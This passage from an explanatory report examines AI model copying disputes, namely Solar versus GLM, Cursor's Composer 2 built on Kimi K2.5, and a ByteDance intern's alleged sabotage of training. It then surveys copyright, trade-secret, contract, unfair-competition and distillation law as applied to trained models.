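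Sionic AI acknowledged the mistake in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which compares the disputed pair with others. The comparisons include INTELLECT-3, which its developers openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi, an independent model from Microsoft.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Fine-tuned copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
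| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The measure used to support the accusation would also have made Phi look like a copy of GLM. Testing it on one independent model beforehand would have exposed the problem.

Each normalisation layer had 4,096 factors, so chance would typically produce a correlation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, positive or negative. The correlation between Solar and GLM averaged 0.013 for matching layers and 0.011 for mismatched ones. If Upstage had copied GLM layer by layer, the matching layers should have had clearly higher correlations, as they did for INTELLECT-3. Fine-tuning had changed more than 90 per cent of the factors in INTELLECT-3's first three layers, but so slightly that the correlation stayed close to 1.

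These factors make up less than 0.0002 per cent of the model's weights, and Sionic AI concluded that they cannot settle whether one model derives from another. They are also easy to tamper with, which is why Yoon and colleagues had avoided them in their paper on Pangu six months earlier. The low correlation is good evidence against an ordinary fine-tuned copy, but it wouldn't rule out copying by someone who had deliberately replaced the factors.

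Upstage replied the day after the accusation. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints (weights saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 watched online. He said a model still counts as trained from scratch if its developer borrows structural ideas or code style, but not if the developer reuses trained weights. People can forge training records, as described earlier, and an audience can't check months of training in an afternoon. But Upstage's account was supported by its producing the records within a day, under public scrutiny.

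Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute had ended by 6 January with a public apology and technical verification. According to the accuser's later analysis, the original argument for copying failed.

This is the closest of the five cases to a false ownership claim between competitors, but Ko did not claim that his own company owned the model, and the published correction points to a statistical error rather than fabricated evidence. The accusation still forced Upstage to open its records to defend itself, and a dishonest accuser could force a company to do the same.

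### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, launched its coding model Composer 2 in 2026 without disclosing that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. A developer then found an internal identifier for Kimi K2.5 in a response from Cursor's service and posted it on X, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor confirmed the connection. The identifier alone would have been weak evidence, since it could have been wrong or out of date.

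Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. That share doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from Kimi. Measuring that would require applying the same training to a different base and comparing the two models.

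The licence allowed commercial use. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which accompanied the earlier Kimi K2, permits anyone to modify and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* puts Cursor's annual revenue at over $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue threshold.

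On those figures, a company relying only on the public licence would have had to display the name. The same article reports that Moonshot employees at first alleged a violation, then deleted their posts. Moonshot later said through its official account that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI. Such an agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so the missing name may not have been a breach.

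Cursor admitted reusing Kimi, and its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the launch announcement should have mentioned it. Moonshot's statement is evidence against unauthorised copying, but buyers of Composer 2 still had reason to want to know where the model came from.

### Which cases come to light

A careful copier would have removed many of the clues in these cases. Changing an internal identifier or editing a configuration file takes minutes, whereas disguising weights takes much more work. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless copiers relative to skilled ones.

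Investigators could also compare weights only because the developers of the suspect models had published them. They could not run such tests on Marlow's app, which outsiders can only query. Even when weights were public, Bin Adil and Aamir observe, past investigations depended on someone with the right skills happening to spend a weekend on them. They also cite a finding that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage, so a missing credit is weak evidence of theft.

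Accusers choose which comparisons to publish. Someone who checks a model against dozens of others and finds no match has nothing to report, while a single striking match can spread widely before anyone tests it. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst error a model-comparison tool can make, and theirs reports each score beside those of unrelated models. It made no false accusations in 107 comparisons. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.8 per cent, which would matter to anyone checking thousands of models.

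### ByteDance and the intern

In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, had sabotaged its training of large language models. Some claimed that he had interfered with thousands of graphics processors and caused more than $10 million in damage. ByteDance denied the reported extent of the damage but confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August, according to eWeek. It said that he had worked on advertising technology and had no experience with its AI Lab.

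In an internal notice described by Marketing-Interactive, ByteDance accused the former intern of writing and modifying code in June and July to attack his team's model training because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. It also said the attack wasted resources. TechNode (2024) reports that, according to ByteDance, the attack disrupted one research project but did not affect official projects or other business.

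ByteDance sued the former intern in Beijing's Haidian district for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to Chen, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, the court had accepted the case by late November, which means only that it would hear it. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) reports that ByteDance declined to comment on the lawsuit. ByteDance has confirmed that it dismissed him, but the details of the sabotage are its allegations against a man it was suing. The sum it claimed is not a measurement of the damage.

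If the allegations are true, they support the laboratory experiments' assumption that someone who can edit training code can disrupt training from inside. They are not evidence that competitors do this. An insider already has the write access that a competitor would first have to obtain. The alleged motive was a grievance within the team, and wasting a research project's computing time would do little to drive customers to a rival.

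None of these five cases involves one company secretly degrading another's model, but a developer without an undamaged version to compare against might never notice such sabotage.

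## Court decisions and the law on models as property

American law has no separate category for trained neural networks, so an owner who wants to sue a copier has to rely on laws written for other things, mainly copyright, trade secret, contract and unfair competition law. The best fit depends on whether the copier took published weights, a service's answers or a dataset. Courts have enforced such rights in a few cases, but none of the main decisions concerns a model copied through its answers.

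### Copyright and its human author

Copyright protects original expression by a human author. To prove infringement, the owner must show that the copyright is valid and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. Fernhill's engineers wrote the training code, so copyright covers the code. It is less clear that copyright covers the weights, because an algorithm calculated them. The engineers chose the network's structure, data and settings, but not the value of any one weight, and a second training run would have produced different values. Fernhill could argue that its engineers' choices shaped the result. Marlow would reply that copyright does not protect the product of a mechanical process just because people designed the process.

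A Chinese court accepted an argument like Fernhill's for a picture that the plaintiff, Li, had made with Stable Diffusion. The National Law Review reports that the court found Li had put considerable intellectual effort into the picture, from conceiving it to selecting the final version. This reasoning doesn't transfer easily to weights, because Li could look at each picture and keep the one that matched the idea, whereas engineers choose between sets of weights by their test scores.

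Copyright gives even less protection against copying a model through its answers. Usually no human wrote the answers, and "blight, 98 per cent" is too short and factual to protect anyway. Copyright protects datasets better. Fernhill's staff took the leaf photographs, which are ordinary copyright works, although a bare label such as "rust" is probably not protected.

The leading decision on training data is Thomson Reuters v. Ross. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, was building a rival search engine. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model...*, Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, and Ross got its training material through an intermediary. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* describes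 this material as roughly 25,000 memos. The memos used headnotes to frame legal questions and paired each question with passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it.

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. In 2025 a judge in Delaware held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, and on 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling. Ross had relied on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh four factors, and National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* sets out how the court of appeals applied them:

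| Factor | In favour of | Court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Thomson Reuters | Ross was building a commercial substitute for Westlaw |
| Nature of the work | Ross | The headnotes were published and mostly factual |
| Amount copied | Thomson Reuters | Ross copied whole headnotes although the court opinions were free |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | The copying threatened Westlaw and a growing market for training data |

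Ross argued that it had copied the headnotes only as an intermediate step and never showed them to users. The court answered that intermediate copying is justified only when there is no other way to reach the unprotected parts of a work. Ross could have used the opinions themselves but found the headnotes easier.

On 2 December, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). Ross's lawyers plan to ask the Supreme Court for review (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). A court in Delaware still has to decide the remaining issues and the damages.

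The decision would help Fernhill if Marlow had copied its photographs to train a competing classifier, but not if Marlow had copied only the classifier, because Ross took human-written text and not Westlaw's search engine. The court also distinguished Ross's system, which found existing passages, from generative AI, which writes new ones. Someone who trains a chatbot on a copied dataset can therefore still argue fair use.

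### Trade secrets

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must show that the information is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it wrongfully. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery.

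Weights on a restricted server and private datasets both fit trade secret law well. Once Fernhill publishes its old weights, they are no longer secret, even if the licence limits them to academic use. If Marlow extracts a copy through a paid account, the weights are still secret, but Marlow can argue that its queries were reverse engineering. Fernhill would have a better argument if Marlow had opened accounts under false names. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of this kind of deception, but no court appears to have ruled on whether it makes extraction trade secret theft.

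The best-known criminal case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. They said he downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left. The 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000 files, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* says prosecutors described more than 500 at the trial. The files covered Google's AI chips, a networking component and the software that coordinates thousands of chips for training. Because the case concerned the hardware and software used to make models, its outcome doesn't settle whether weights can be trade secrets.

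In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A federal judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out half of the conviction on 20 August, as Reuters reports in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government.

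Ding's seven convictions for trade secret theft remained. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for a theft he called systematic and brazen. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

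Google could rely on records of what its own employee had copied. A company that accuses a competitor of receiving secrets also has to connect the competitor to the taking. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, failed to do this when it sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that departing employees took confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time.

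xAI tried again, concentrating on Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* says that, according to xAI, Li discussed information connected with the release of Grok 4. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains, she held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* adds that xAI had also failed to show that Li disclosed any secrets in the presentation. This time she did not allow xAI to amend its complaint.

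Lin decided both motions without a trial. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the dismissals did not decide whether anyone took anything from xAI. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained xAI's secrets.

Sarah Tishler, a litigator whose comments the law firm Beck Reed Riden republished, said that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the alleged secrets. That standard is slightly too strict, because the act also covers acquiring a secret without using it, if the recipient knew or should have known that it was acquired by improper means. If one of Fernhill's engineers moved to Marlow and Marlow's classifier then improved, Fernhill would still need evidence of what the engineer brought and what Marlow knew.

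### Contracts and the people they bind

To win a contract claim, the owner must prove that the defendant agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. This is the most natural claim against someone who copies a model by training on its answers, because a provider's terms can forbid customers to train competing models. Fernhill's terms would bind Marlow if Marlow's staff had accepted them when they opened the account. A company that buys stored conversations from a reseller has not agreed to those terms.

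The owner may be able to sue someone outside the contract for interfering with it, by proving that the defendant knew of the contract and induced someone to break it. Thomson Reuters also made this claim against Ross, but the 2026 appeal dealt only with copyright.

Published weights are harder to protect. A licence gives permission to do something the law would otherwise forbid, so if copyright does not cover weights, someone who never agreed to the licence may not need permission. Fernhill could enforce its academic-only terms against the student who clicked "accept", but perhaps not against Marlow, which downloaded the student's version from a site that had dropped the terms. Many open-weight licences would have the same weakness. Contract damages also usually compensate for a loss rather than punish the breach, so Fernhill would have to show how much it had lost in customers or fees.

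### Unfair competition and the B612 case

A Chinese court has filled part of this gap. Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, has an effect that turns photographs into comic-style pictures. Douyin's operator sued Yiruike over a similar effect in its camera app, B612. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment against Yiruike. According to MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025), the court found that Yiruike had unlawfully built the structure and parameters of Douyin's model into its own app.

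China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* reports that the court rejected copyright as the basis for protection and relied on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which requires businesses to act in good faith. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) quotes the ruling that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests" under that law. Douyin therefore didn't need to show that a human had authored each parameter or that the model was secret. Not having to prove secrecy matters for a model that ships inside an app, because such a model is hard to keep secret.

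The ruling came on appeal, which normally ends a case in China. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court released a list of typical cases on unfair competition, including one on model weights, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). Typical cases are meant to make decisions more consistent in a system not based on binding precedent.

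Mondaq also describes a case in which a company scraped product data from an online shopping platform to help merchants set up shops elsewhere. The court held that the platform had rights in the collection because it had invested significant resources in gathering and processing the data lawfully. The scraping had also raised the platform's costs and diverted its traffic. Fernhill could make a similar argument about its labelled photographs, including the labels that copyright might not cover.

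Neither case decides whether training a student network on another model's answers is unfair. Yiruike took the original model's parameters, whereas a student network has its own. A Chinese court might still object to a competitor free-riding on someone else's investment. American courts are less able to do so because federal copyright law overrides many state claims about copying.

The table gives a rough assessment of each route, assuming that the owner can prove the facts.

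| Route | Published weights | Copying through answers | Private dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Doubtful, for want of a human author | Weak | Strong for photographs and written notes, weak for bare labels |
| Trade secrets | Unavailable for what the owner released | Uncertain, better if the copier used deception | Strong if the owner guarded it |
| Contract | Binds people who accepted the licence | Binds the account holder | Binds staff, contractors and customers |
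| Unfair competition in China | Supported by the B612 ruling | Untested | Supported by the scraping ruling |

### The proof that courts have accepted

No court appears to have relied on a watermark or fingerprint to find that someone copied a model. The decided cases used more conventional evidence. In the Ding trial, prosecutors traced confidential files from Google's network to his personal account. In B612, the court made its finding about the models' structure and parameters, which are stronger evidence of copying than similar cartoons from two apps.

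According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the Ross judge himself compared the headnotes with Ross's training memos and the original court opinions. He treated a memo that looked more like the headnote than the opinion as "strong circumstantial evidence of actual copying". The opinion served as a control, as an independent model does in a fingerprint test, because two people summarising the same opinion will use some of the same words. He needed no expert because he used headnotes in his own work, but a judge could not compare 25 million weights this way.

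A defendant may also withhold the material to be compared. In a Chinese dispute over ordinary software, Meishe accused ByteDance's Douyin of copying its code. OFweek reports that ByteDance refused to hand over its source code, so the court examined decompiled code, a readable version reconstructed from the finished program, and found substantial similarity. A former Meishe employee who had moved to ByteDance was a key witness. An expert could similarly extract a model from Marlow's app and compare its weights with Fernhill's. If the model ran only on Marlow's servers, Fernhill would need a court order to obtain the weights or would have to rely on querying the model.

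Before admitting expert evidence, American federal judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether other specialists accept it. Many fingerprints have uncertain false-alarm rates, which would make evidence based on them harder to admit. A trigger set with random labels and a dated commitment would be easier to defend. Even if the match were perfect, the court would have to decide whether the defendant had permission.

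### Sabotage and false claims

Computer misuse law covers the clearest cases of sabotage. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation, and its definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. An intruder who altered a developer's stored model weights would fit this description. An employee who was allowed to edit the training code but used that access to ruin a training run might also fit it, although his lawyers would argue that his authorisation covered the change.

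Mislabelled photographs would be harder to sue over, because Fernhill invited the public to upload them. Fernhill might have a contract claim if contributors had promised to label honestly, or a fraud claim if Marlow had lied to get paid work as a labeller. For any claim, Fernhill would have to prove intent, and a wrong label looks the same whether it was accidental or deliberate. The nearest known case is ByteDance's suit against its former intern.

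A claimant who falsely tells others that a competitor stole a model may be liable for defamation. The competitor must generally show that the statement was factual, false and damaging to its reputation. A letter sent only to the competitor would not be defamatory. American law also largely protects statements made in court proceedings, though a court can punish someone who fabricates evidence. A claimant who knowingly used a forged trigger set to obtain a settlement could be liable for fraud. Sionic AI's mistaken comparison of Solar and GLM would not be fraud without proof that the accuser knew it was wrong. No court appears to have decided a case about a deliberately forged claim to a neural network.

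### Measures against distillation

In 2026 American lawmakers began to treat unauthorised distillation as a matter of national security. On 15 April Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill concerns foreign adversaries who extract key technical features from closed-source, American-owned models. It would require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow it to impose sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none after a session on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank.

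The bill would not help Fernhill against Marlow if both were American. It also would not cover Moonshot's alleged distillation of gpt-oss-20b, which is not a closed-source model.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports legislation because it thinks existing laws on computer misuse and trade secrets are probably too weak to deal with state-affiliated copying on an industrial scale. But it objects that the bill defines model extraction too broadly because the definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. A company writes those terms, so it could turn ordinary research into a sanctionable attack by adding a clause. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June was meant to protect legitimate work by distinguishing authorised training from extraction attacks. However, it defined authorised training as training that follows the owner's terms,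 so the owner would still decide what was authorised.

The Kratsios memo of April (NSTM-4) set out the executive branch's position but did not create a new offence or give developers a right to sue. IAPS recommended that the government consider adding the companies responsible to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still calling for the bill to be passed and for such companies to be added to the list.

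A second, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. It sets no deadline for the standards. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, Representatives Harrigan and Whitesides introduced the bill on 22 October, and the House sent it to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

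*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annual defence bill, to which lawmakers sometimes attach stalled proposals, was still pending on 1 December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
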